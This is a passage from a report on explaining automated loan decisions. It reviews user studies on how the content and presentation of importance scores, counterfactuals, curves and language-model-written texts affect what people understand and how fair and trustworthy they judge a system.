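| Did this value help or hurt? | Does not answer it | Answers it relative to the reference values | Shows that it hurt if changing it alone would reverse a refusal |
| What would happen if this value rose? | Does not answer it | Answers it only if the model is close to linear | Answers it only for the change described |
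| What would change the decision? | Does not answer it | Does not answer it in general | Answers it, usually with one of several possible changes |

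## Is presentation separate from content, and does it matter?

The answers in the table above depend only on what an explanation contains. If content can be separated from presentation, the answers should be the same whether Ana's bank sends her a letter, shows her a chart or phones her.

Nunes and Jannach, in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, found the separation workable for a large body of research. They reviewed 217 studies of systems that give advice, from early expert systems to film recommenders. Of these, 190 proposed a way of explaining the advice. Nunes and Jannach labelled each proposal by the information it gave the user, merged labels that meant the same thing, and ended up with 17 kinds of content in four groups:

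- the user's preferences and inputs, such as which inputs determined the advice
- the system's reasoning, such as the chain of rules it applied
- background information, such as what similar users liked
- the options and their features, such as the pros and cons of each.

They then labelled the same proposals by how each presented information, using eight codes that included "other" and "not specified". Text was the most common form, with 109 proposals, followed by graphs or trees with 19, other visualisations with 17 and lists with 14. Only one system presented its explanations as speech.

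The best evidence that the content and presentation labels measure different things comes from comparing them. In 104 proposals, the explanation contained a trace of the system's reasoning, but only five proposals displayed anything as a log or trace. Nearly all the traces must have reached users in another form, probably as sentences in most cases.

Separating content from presentation lets engineers work on each independently. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, trace the idea to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which divided the work into generating an explanation and presenting it through an interface. A bank that keeps these stages separate can redesign a chart without recalculating any importance scores, and can check the scores separately.

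### Two meanings of "format"

Many researchers use the word "format" for content as well as presentation. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people to choose between explanations, both for targeted advertisements and for loan decisions. The explanations varied in "format" (a counterfactual or an importance ranking), "complexity" (three or six features) and "specificity" (detailed features, such as the websites a person had visited, or broad ones, such as categories of website). All three affect what a reader can learn about the model, so they concern content.

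Ramon and colleagues found that people generally liked counterfactuals less than rankings, though this preference was weaker after a negative decision such as a refused loan. The finding is about what people want to know, but a designer who saw only that people prefer one "format" to another could mistake it for advice about layout.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) use "explanation format" to mean the choice between a bar chart, a list of rules and a paragraph of text. They compared ways of displaying explanations, whereas Ramon and colleagues compared types of explanation. The two studies therefore have little relevance to each other, although the title of the 2025 paper, *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, seems to contradict Ramon and colleagues.

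Surveys also mix presentation with content. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, describe an earlier classification in which "presentation format" covers visual, verbal and analytic explanations, as well as the specifics of the content. Analytic explanations give numerical measures or structured visualisations, so the label partly describes content. Even Dhar and colleagues, who separate what to explain from how to deliver it, treat whether to include a confidence score as a question of delivery, although the score adds information about the prediction in any format.

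### A test for sameness of content

One can avoid most of this confusion with a simple test. Two displays differ only in presentation if a careful reader could draw the same correct conclusions about the model from either of them. If one display supports a correct conclusion that the other does not, they differ in content. Here are some pairs that Ana's bank might compare:

| One display | Another display | Same content? |
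|---|---|---|
| A table of Ana's contributions: −10, +5, −16 and 0 | Bars labelled with these numbers | Yes |
| The same table | Bars with no numbers or scale | No, because only the order, the direction and the rough proportions remain |
| "An income of 59 would have been enough" | "You needed 19 more in income" | Yes for Ana, who knows that she earns 40, but not for someone who doesn't |
| An income of 59 with a loan of 15 | Any income from 64 to 80 with any loan from 5 to 20 | No |

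The third pair shows that we have to specify what the reader already knows. The last pair is a point counterfactual and a region counterfactual, both with Ana's three missed payments unchanged. Ana can't tell from the point counterfactual whether an income of 64 would be enough for a loan of 20, or from the region counterfactual whether an income of 59 would be enough for a loan of 15.

The test assumes a reader with plenty of time because it is about what the displays contain. A hurried customer may well miss something in a paragraph that she would have seen in a chart. That is an effect of presentation, and one can measure it only if both displays contain the fact. The test counts only correct conclusions because people can draw false ones from almost anything.

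Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, propose a numerical measure that is related but not the same:

> information retained = I(A; U) / H(A)

A stands for the importance scores and U for the user's understanding of them after the explanation. H(A) measures the initial uncertainty about the scores, and I(A; U) measures how much of it the user's understanding removes. A result of 1 means that no information was lost. A lower result doesn't show whether the display left something out or the user failed to take it in. Finding out which requires comparing the displays themselves.

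### How a change of form can change the content

In practice, it is hard to change the form of an explanation without changing its content. Rounding is a simple example. Suppose the bank wants to show Ben, Ana's neighbour, a tidy version of his Shapley values, and rounds them to the nearest 10:

| | Exact contribution | Rounded contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | 0 |
| Loan | −12.5 | −10 |
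| Missed payments | +8 | +10 |
| Address | −2.5 | 0 |
| Total | −5 | 0 |

Ben can no longer see that his address counted against him, or even that he scored below the reference applicant, whom the bank approved. The change removes the fact he would most want to know, though the designer may think of it as a matter of layout. A chart on a small screen can have the same effect if the bar for −2.5 is too short to notice.

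Shortening a list has similar consequences. When Ramon and colleagues show three features instead of six, or replace individual websites with a category such as "Marketing", the reader can no longer work out the missing features or websites.

Some charts also contain too much information for a readable text. A SHAP "beeswarm" plot shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction in every case in a dataset. Each feature has a row, and each row has a dot for each case. The dot's position shows the contribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. For 1,000 applicants and the bank's four features, the plot has 4,000 dots. A text with the same content would list thousands of numbers, so a readable paragraph would have to summarise them. An experiment that compared the plot with that paragraph would therefore change both content and form.

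A critic could also say that the test ignores how charts help people compare numbers. If Ana sees bars for −16 and −10 side by side, she can tell at a glance that her missed payments counted against her more than her income did, and by roughly how much. She could make the same comparison from a sentence containing both numbers, but she would have to think of doing so. This is a good reason to study presentation, but the distinction is still needed, because if the sentence had left out one of the numbers, nobody could tell whether the chart was easier to use or simply contained more information.

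### Tables, sentences and number lines

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues varied content and presentation separately in one experiment. They trained a model on public loan data to approve or reject applications based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the loan's size and term. They then showed explanations of rejected applications to 252 people without specialist knowledge.

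Half of the versions gave point counterfactuals and half gave region counterfactuals. For one application, the point version gave an applicant income of 854 dollars and the region version gave a range from 412 to 1,013 dollars. Each type came in three forms: a table of numbers, sentences, and a set of number lines with a dot for each point or a shaded bar for each range. Each participant saw only one of the six combinations.

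The three forms used the same values and colours and listed the features in alphabetical order. A careful reader could draw the same conclusions from any of them, so they differ only in presentation. The regions contain more information than the points, so those two differ in content.

Participants answered twelve questions, four of each of these kinds:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
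- How likely is the system to approve this new application?
- Which feature of this approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a rejection?

They could earn up to two dollars extra for correct answers. The results differed greatly between points and regions:

| Average result | Point | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
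| Predictions made with confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

A prediction counted as confident if the participant chose "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely". Participants' comments suggest why regions helped so much. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 wrote that they judged applications by how close they were to the counterfactual. This is unreliable, because an application can be very close to it and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Of the 127 who saw regions, 59 wrote that they checked whether the values fell within the ranges.

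The form of presentation had no detectable effect on the number of correct answers. VanNostrand and colleagues also calculated that their results were about 22 times as likely if form made no difference as if it made one. This is better evidence than just failing to find an effect, which could also result from having too few participants. The advantage of regions may have depended on the form, but the evidence for this did not meet the strict standard the researchers had set because they were testing eight hypotheses. They also found no effect of form alone on satisfaction or trust.

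The form did affect how long people took. On average, they answered the twelve questions in 6.00 minutes with number lines, 7.02 with the table and 8.17 with sentences. Only the difference between number lines and sentences was statistically reliable. The researchers suspect that people had to scan the sentences several times to find the values they needed.

Two minutes may matter more outside the experiment than in it. The participants were paid to finish and had a reason to answer correctly. A customer reading a letter from her bank can stop at any point, so a presentation that takes longer to read might well leave her knowing less.

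Presentation also changed how content affected confidence. People who saw regions were more confident than people who saw points when the explanations used tables or sentences. With number lines, confidence did not differ significantly, even though regions still led to better understanding. A designer who relied on people's confidence might therefore conclude that regions have no advantage on a number line.

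The three forms were deliberately similar, which limits how far the results generalise. VanNostrand and colleagues acknowledge that more varied designs might produce larger differences in understanding. But the more two designs differ, the harder it is to keep their content the same.

Sixty-nine of the 252 participants were confused about why certain values would have led to approval, for instance when borrowing more would have done so. This was one of the participants' main complaints, and changing the presentation could not have resolved it because the explanations did not contain the reason.

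### Text and speech

It is easy to keep the wording the same in speech, because a computer can read out the sentence it would otherwise display. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) did this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and a computer-controlled partner make soup together. The partner announced what it was about to do, such as serving the soup. Fourteen people read these messages on the screen, ten heard them, and another fourteen played without messages.

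The readers scored 113 points on average and the listeners 116, a negligible difference, and both groups found the game about equally mentally demanding. But the listeners reported a weaker working bond with their partner. They rated it 3.23 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.26 for the readers and 4.65 for the people who received no messages.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice leads people to expect a real teammate. The computer-controlled partner chose its next task again at every moment, so it often announced one task and did another. One person who read the announcements also noticed this, but people who heard them could hardly miss it.

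Alternatively, the two groups may not have received the same content, although the wording was identical. Each written message stayed at the bottom of the screen for four seconds while the players were busy elsewhere. Several readers missed the messages at first, and one noticed them only in the last of the four sessions. Some readers may have liked their partner better because they didn't know what it had promised.

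The groups were also so small that the researchers calculate they could reliably have detected only a very large difference in performance between text and speech. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two work equally well. The evidence for a difference in the bond is statistically stronger, because the difference remained significant after a correction for testing 13 measures. It may not carry over to a bank, though, because a refusal read out over the telephone doesn't involve a partner that keeps changing its decisions.

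Without testing any people, Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that text is more efficient to understand and that voice brings people's trust closer to what the system deserves. They generated artificial importance scores, made assumptions about the length and difficulty of the messages and the listener's capacity, and calculated 360 results. They measure efficiency as information retained divided by mental load, which is bound to favour text if one assumes that speech is more tiring and that listeners retain less.

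The results on trust are even harder to interpret. Based on earlier research, the paper suggests that a voice may make people trust a system somewhat too much, yet in its simulation the error in trust was smaller with voice. The simulation may help researchers decide what to test on people, but it provides no evidence about how people react.

### Experiments that changed content and form together

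Chakraborty and colleagues had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated egg cooker, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude, until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. A program suggested values using Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by trying some and updating its estimates. The suggestions were slightly wrong, and the explanations indicated which settings to adjust.

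Each participant first cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three more with a bar chart, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. They had up to five attempts at each egg. Of the eggs cooked without explanations, 29 per cent came out perfect, compared with 54 per cent of those cooked with them. Since everyone cooked without explanations first, practice may account for part of the improvement.

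The three forms led to no significant differences in success, the number of attempts, perceived understanding or trust. Only the rules and the text had the same content. Both named the settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. GPT-4, a language model, wrote the text to a fixed template, and the researchers checked its facts by hand. The bar chart's bar lengths also showed how much changing each setting was likely to worsen the result. If this extra information helped people but the chart was harder to use, the two effects could have cancelled out.

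The paper's results therefore don't fully support its title. With 71 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, even between the rules and the text. VanNostrand and colleagues provide better evidence that changing an explanation's form can leave understanding unchanged, because they tested how strongly their results favoured no effect.

Other researchers have found that the form of presentation does matter. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed 80 people information about models as either text or scatterplots. The format significantly changed how fair people thought the models were. According to VanNostrand and colleagues' summary, the models concerned loans and reoffending, and people who read the text judged them fairer.

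The displays in this experiment probably did not have the same content. A scatterplot normally has a dot for each case, so a reader may spot two similar people whom a model treated differently. A written summary usually leaves out individual cases. The experiment is good evidence that a company can influence judgements of fairness through its choice of display, but the difference in judgements may come from what each display reveals.

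VanNostrand and colleagues also describe an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues (2021) on a system that estimated how long an article would take to read. Participants understood the system best when they saw text and visuals together. If the text and visuals contained the same facts, this is an effect of presentation, perhaps because people could use one to check their reading of the other. If each contained something the other did not, participants who saw both simply had more information. In either case, the finding does not conflict with the results on loan counterfactuals, because VanNostrand and colleagues did not test a combination of forms.

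### When a language model writes the text

Language models now make it easy to add text to a chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, reported an experiment with 128 people and seven explanation charts, including some made with SHAP and LIME. Everyone saw each chart once by itself and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The beeswarm plot scored lowest of the seven on perceived understanding.

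After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about their understanding and trust. The text raised the average rating for "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Improvements were similar in an earlier run with 63 people and texts written by an older model, GPT-4o.

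These numbers measure how well participants thought they understood the models. None of the questions had a right answer, so participants may have understood the models better or only felt that they did. Truss and colleagues mention both possibilities. They also found that nearly all the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding, so if that understanding was an illusion, much of the extra trust may have had no basis.

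Another reason for caution is that people spent only about 5 per cent longer on the pages with text, even though each text had six parts. This difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The text may have helped people read the charts faster, or many of them may have skimmed it.

Truss and colleagues did not try to keep the content the same. They gave the language model each chart along with facts about the prediction task, the data and the model's performance. They also asked it to explain how to read the chart, offer an example or analogy, and say how the system helps its users. One chart was a photograph of a circuit board with colours marking the area where a model suspected a fault. The accompanying text added that such coloured images had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82 per cent. This comparison is not in the image, and it gives people an obvious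 reason to trust the system. The experiment shows that adding this kind of text raises people's ratings, but not that words convey a chart's content better than the chart does.

Extra content can be helpful, provided that it is true. The difficulty is that a reader can't tell which sentences come from the importance scores and which the language model has added. Suppose that Ana's bank gives a language model her four contributions, −10 for income, +5 for the loan, −16 for missed payments and 0 for the address, and asks it for a friendly letter. These made-up sentences would all sound natural in it:

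| Sentence in the letter | Does it follow from the contributions? |
|---|---|
| "Compared with our reference applicant, your missed payments lowered your score by 16 points." | Yes |
| "Your missed payments suggest that you might struggle with another loan." | No, because the contributions give no reason for the penalty |
| "If you had missed no payments, you would have got the loan." | No, although it is true, because one needs the formula and the threshold to work it out |
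| "Your address plays no part in our decisions." | No, and it is false, because the district rule applies to loans above 25 |

The third sentence turns an importance-based explanation into a counterfactual one. The fourth states a fact about Ana's application as if it were true of the whole model, which could mislead her if she later applied for a loan of 30.

Truss and colleagues point out that the chart may misrepresent the model and the text may misrepresent the chart. Checking the text against the chart catches only the second error. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier work on image explanations in which describing the highlighted areas in words made the explanations seem more helpful but less faithful. Their own approach, which uses a fixed template and a manual check, is safer, but a bank that sends thousands of letters would have to automate the check.

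Readers' ratings of their own understanding would not reveal such errors, because a confidently worded false sentence may well raise those ratings. Truss and colleagues also recommend testing what people have understood and whether they can spot mistakes. For Ana's letter, one could ask readers whether her address might affect a future application. Readers who have seen only the four contributions should answer that they can't tell, while those who believed the last sentence in the table would say no.

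## What people learn from each type, and what they wrongly infer

The question about Ana's address tests whether readers recognize the limits of an explanation. Most experiments instead test whether people who have seen explanations can predict what the model will do. Many also record whether people liked the explanations, which is easier to measure but is weak evidence of understanding.

### Predicting the model

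Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people an invented app that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, length of the drinking session, body weight, sex, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 drinkers. After each prediction they saw the correct answer, together with one of these:

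- a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4
- a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units
- only the verdict, that John was over the limit.

Participants then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. Over both rounds, the counterfactual group got 63.6 per cent right, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the verdict-only group 59.0 per cent. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so guessing would have given about 50 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and verdict-only groups was statistically reliable, and it was less than two extra correct answers in 40.

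The causal explanation names one feature without assigning it a weight, so it is close to a factor-based explanation with a single item. Its advantage over most factor lists is that Warren and colleagues only used features whose change alone would have reversed the verdict, while a lender's list may include factors for which this isn't true.

Whichever explanation they saw, participants improved between the two rounds on cases that depended on sex or a full stomach, but not on those that depended on units, weight or time. A feature with two possible values is probably easier to learn about than one like weight, which took 36 values in the experiment. Bank customers might likewise find it easier to learn that a model uses a yes-or-no feature than to learn how much income it requires.

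Röber and colleagues compared importance scores, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals (the regions described earlier) and no explanation. Their 236 participants used a model that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features, and the counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the model's estimate by 50,000 euros. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the details of the house, the model's estimate and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group made reliably smaller errors than the group without explanations, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The errors of the importance and point groups were between those of the other two groups.

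Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between any two types of explanation, though they conclude that intervals are clearly superior. Estimating the true price is also an indirect test of understanding, because the model was fairly accurate and a participant could do well by copying its estimate. For the next 20 houses, participants saw only the details and guessed the model's estimate, which is much closer to what "understanding the model" normally means. None of the explanations made a significant difference to those guesses.

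VanNostrand and colleagues found a large advantage for regions in their loan experiment. Their participants could consult the explanation while they answered, whereas those who guessed the model's house prices had to rely on their memory of earlier houses. It seems people can look up answers in a region without learning much about the rest of the model.

How much people already know about the subject also matters. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran the same experiment on two subjects. They asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each participant saw either no explanation or one of four types: the importance of each feature to the model, its contribution to the individual prediction,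 similar cases, or a counterfactual. For each of 32 cases, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. At the end they answered factual questions about the model and rated how well they understood it.

The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two subjects. According to a summary in *Guided By AI* (2024), contributions to individual predictions helped people notice when the model was uncertain. But Wang and Yin's main conclusion was that we should expect a type of explanation to work better or worse depending on what people know about the subject. Most people have some idea why a bank would care about missed payments, so a result from a loan experiment may not hold for a model that classifies forests.

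### Satisfaction is a different measure

Warren and colleagues also asked how satisfying the explanations were. Out of 40 points, counterfactuals scored 27.8, the verdict with no explanation 25.9 and causal explanations 22.8. People were reliably more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, although the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. The difference between causal explanations and no explanation may be due to chance. A company that relied on these ratings might stop naming factors, even though the accuracy results, if anything, favour naming them.

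Some experiments collect only ratings. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024), 280 people rated explanations of credit-risk predictions. One type listed the one, two or three most relevant features without weights. About 70 per cent of participants found it understandable, compared with 75 per cent for counterfactuals. Only about 40 per cent found each type detailed enough. Across all types, including a more complicated counterfactual, this share rose from about 35 per cent for one feature to 60 per cent for three.

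The type of explanation people prefer also depends on what they are trying to do. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations of what automated homes do, such as why a lamp had come on. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible. Someone checking a refusal for errors may well want a different explanation from someone planning a new application.

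Developers who compare methods for generating counterfactuals usually ask nobody, and calculate measures of quality instead. Here are three such measures for two of Ana's counterfactuals, with distance on the scale of bank P, whose customers' incomes vary widely:

| | Income of 59 | Income of 43 and one missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from Ana's application | 1.9 | 2.3 |
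| Share of total importance in the changed features | 32% | 84% |

The last row uses Ana's contributions of −10, +5, −16 and 0. Their absolute values add up to 31. Income accounts for 10 of this, and income and missed payments together account for 26. The first counterfactual is better on two measures and the second on one, so a developer needs a way to tell which measure matters to people.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven measures, including versions of those in the table. Only one measure was significantly related to the overall ratings. It compares how close the altered case is to real cases with the new result and to real cases with other results. Its correlation with the ratings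 was 0.307, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings between counterfactuals.

The pattern also changed with the topic. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated moderately to strongly with some ratings. For obesity, most correlations had the opposite sign, and for heart disease none were significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. The reverse may be true, because 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst, but either way people's preferences differed between topics. Combining several measures did not predict the ratings well either.

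With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the experiment could reliably detect only strong relationships, so weaker ones may exist. The measures can still be useful, because a smaller change may be easier for Ana to make, whether or not a stranger finds it satisfying. But a developer can't assume that people will understand counterfactuals, or even think them good explanations, just because the counterfactuals change few features.

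### Conclusions that an explanation cannot support

A person can read an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that its content cannot support, which is an out-of-scope inference. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people for such inferences, using simple models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of global feature importance, a counterfactual in words, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the features, and the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree.

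For each explanation, participants judged two statements, but the explanation gave enough information to decide only one of them. With the importance chart, for example, they judged whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

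People did best on what the explanations showed. They judged 85 per cent of these statements correctly for the map, 68 per cent for the importance chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the model itself. They were much worse at noticing when an explanation left something out. For counterfactuals, 39 per cent correctly answered "cannot infer", not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers, and significantly fewer did so for the other explanations. On average, participants chose this answer fewer than two times in eight, although it was right four times.

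Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to misinterpret. The importance chart and the map fit this pattern, since people found them easier than the counterfactual and read more into them. The model itself fits less well, because people found it hard to understand but were not reliably better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy explanations. Each type also had its own form of presentation, so the difference between the counterfactual and the importance chart may be partly due to one being text and the other a chart.

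A bank could not find these mistakes by asking customers how sure they were. Among people who saw the importance chart, those who wrongly thought it showed whether the second statement was true were more confident than those who realised it did not.

### A curve for one feature

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues looked more closely at how such mistakes arise. Besides importance charts and counterfactuals, they used individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. To draw one, a program changes a single feature of a person's application, keeps everything else as it is, and plots the score that the model gives for each value. These are some points on the curve for the size of Ana's loan:

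| Loan | 5 | 15 (Ana) | 25 | 26 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 41 | 31 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Ana's curve shows that her score falls by one point for each extra thousand, except between 25 and 26 thousand, where it falls by 6. Neither her importance scores nor her counterfactuals show this. But the curve doesn't show that the district rule causes the larger drop, and it applies only to Ana. The curve for an applicant from a district that the bank has not flagged would not have that drop.

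The curves don't rank the features either, because how steep they look depends on the units and the scale of the chart. Importance also depends on whom Ana is compared with, which doesn't affect her curves.

### What nine people read into the explanations

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Participants were shown the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and, like Ana, had a score of 31 but needed 50. They looked at his importance chart, his counterfactual and his curves, one at a time. For each one, they had to say which features had mattered most, whether a certain value had helped or hurt him, what would happen if that value rose, and what he could change to reach 50. All four questions could not be answered from any single explanation.

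The nine generally understood what each explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom said so, and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked:

| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | People who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | The sign and size of a contribution show what would happen if the feature rose | 4 |
| Importance chart | The signs show how to change the features to improve the score | 3 |
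| Counterfactual | The features it changes are the ones that mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of a change shows whether the present value helped or hurt | 4 |
| Curves | The steepness or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | 9 |
| Curves | The present position on a curve shows whether the value helped or hurt | 6 |
| Curves | Other applicants have similar curves | 9 |

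One participant saw that three of Alex's features had contributed negatively and inferred that their values must be low and that he should raise them. The same reasoning would imply that Ana should miss more payments, since her missed payments contributed −16. People would reject that conclusion because they know what a missed payment is, but common sense is much less help in judging the number of loans a person has held, which was one of Alex's features.

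The mistake about counterfactuals is easier to make. If Ana's bank tells her that an income of 59 would have been enough, she could easily think income was the main reason for the refusal. But compared with the reference applicant, her missed payments took 16 points off her score and her income only 10. If a higher income alone would reverse the refusal, she can correctly infer that her present income hurt her, at least compared with the higher one. Such an inference about direction becomes unsafe when a counterfactual changes several features together, or when the reader wants to know how the value compares with an average applicant's.

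All nine also assumed that they could work out the result of several changes by adding the effects from separate curves. Xuan and colleagues count this as a correct use of the curves, but it works only if the features do not interact. Changing Ana's address has no effect at her present loan of 15, and raising the loan to 30 would lower her score by 20 points, to 11. Adding the two effects gives 11 for a loan of 30 at an address that the bank has not flagged. The real score would be 30 + 40 − 30 − 24 = 16, because the district rule would not apply at that address.

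Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they leave out details of how a method works. This causes problems only when someone asks a question whose answer depends on those details.

### Correcting the mistakes

People may not correct themselves even when they see all the explanations together. Xuan and colleagues gave the same nine people a dashboard that contained the answers to all four questions. Participants tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another could not understand the importance chart and ignored it.

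A chat system that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct wrong inferences. One participant read about feature importance but still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. The system had given the right information but had not explained what was wrong with that belief.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a system that addresses the misunderstanding first. A language model, GPT-5.1, compares the user's question with notes on what each explanation method can and cannot show. If the question can't be answered from the explanation on the screen, the system tells the user why and then provides a suitable one. If Ana looked at the +5 for her loan and asked whether to borrow less, such a system would explain why she can't work that out from the +5 and then show her the curve for the loan.

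In a test of the system, 316 people saw either importance charts or curves. A third received only the explanation and a short note about it. Another third could also question a chat system that stated the limits of the explanation, and the rest used the full system, which also supplied a suitable explanation. The chat users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chat. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

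| Correct answers (%) | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and another explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance charts, all questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| Importance charts, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| Curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Without help, people who saw importance charts recognised unanswerable questions about as often as if they had chosen answers at random. With the full system, they recognised about two-thirds. They also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, where accuracy rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent, so they had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. (The figures for the two kinds of question imply overall scores of 44.3 and 71.6 per cent instead of the reported 49.3 and 76.0, but the improvement is about 27 points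 either way.)

Part of this improvement may come from practice, because the chat users spent about six minutes longer on the study and were instructed to find out what the explanation could and could not show. Comparing the two chat groups is fairer, because they had the same instructions and took almost the same time. Supplying another explanation raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 16 points for importance charts and 26 points for curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing an explanation that does answer the question makes the limits of the first one clearer.

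The experiment did not test a chat system that supplied another explanation without stating the limits of the first, so the evidence that this approach is not enough comes only from the nine interviews. The experiment also left out counterfactuals, even though seven of the nine interviewees had misread them. The system also made mistakes. It chose a suitable tool for 83 of the 100 user questions that Xuan and colleagues checked.

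The ratings again differed from the test results. Among people who saw importance charts, those who learned only about the chart's limits understood it better than those who saw it without help, but rated it as less detailed. A bank that chose its letters by customer ratings might therefore remove the warnings that prevent mistakes. The full system did not have this drawback, presumably because it also gave people the information they were looking for. More than three-quarters of the questions users typed were about something their explanation did not show.

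### Real applicants

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, judging somebody else's case. Ana would know her own finances and have a strong reason to read carefully, but she might also be upset or seize on whatever gave her hope. The experiments can't show whether she would make more or fewer mistakes than the participants did.

The people recruited for these studies may also understand explanations better than a bank's customers would. Nearly all the participants in the house-price experiment had university degrees, and in the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, people with more education were better at recognising what the explanations left out. Training doesn't remove the problem, though. Xuan and colleagues' 2026 paper cites earlier research in which data scientists also misunderstood importance scores.

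None of the participants had to act on their conclusions, so a wrong answer about Alex had no consequences for them. Ana, however, could spend two years changing the wrong thing. To find out how often applicants make this mistake, a lender would have to follow those it refused and record what they understood from the letter, what they changed and whether they got a loan the next time. It would also have to test full lists of factors, which none of these experiments did. Ana's list includes her address, and a customer who sees it may well assume that it counted against her.

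## How each type affects judgements of fairness and trust

An applicant can misread an explanation and still feel that the bank treated her fairly, or read it correctly and feel wronged. Researchers usually measure these reactions by asking people how far they agree with statements about a system's fairness or trustworthiness. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of how fair people think such systems are, nearly all from Western democracies. They describe several kinds of fairness, and three of them matter most here:

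- distributive fairness, which concerns who gets the loans
- procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank decides, for instance whether it applies the same rules to everyone and lets people correct mistakes
- informational fairness, which concerns whether the bank explains its decisions adequately.

A bank can explain a decision well and still give people good reason to think its procedure unfair. For example, it might tell a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan if he had lived in another district.

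### Adding one type at a time

Schoeffer and colleagues tested all three types of explanation on 397 people, who each read about two applicants whom a finance company had refused a home loan. The first group learned only of the refusals. The second also saw the eleven factors that the company's model had considered, with the applicant's details. The third saw the factors and their order of importance, and the fourth saw all of this and three counterfactuals, each changing one factor. All the explanations were plain text.

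Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with five statements about informational fairness and six about trustworthiness. They could also write down what information was missing.

| Explanation | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Factors and importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Factors, importance and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

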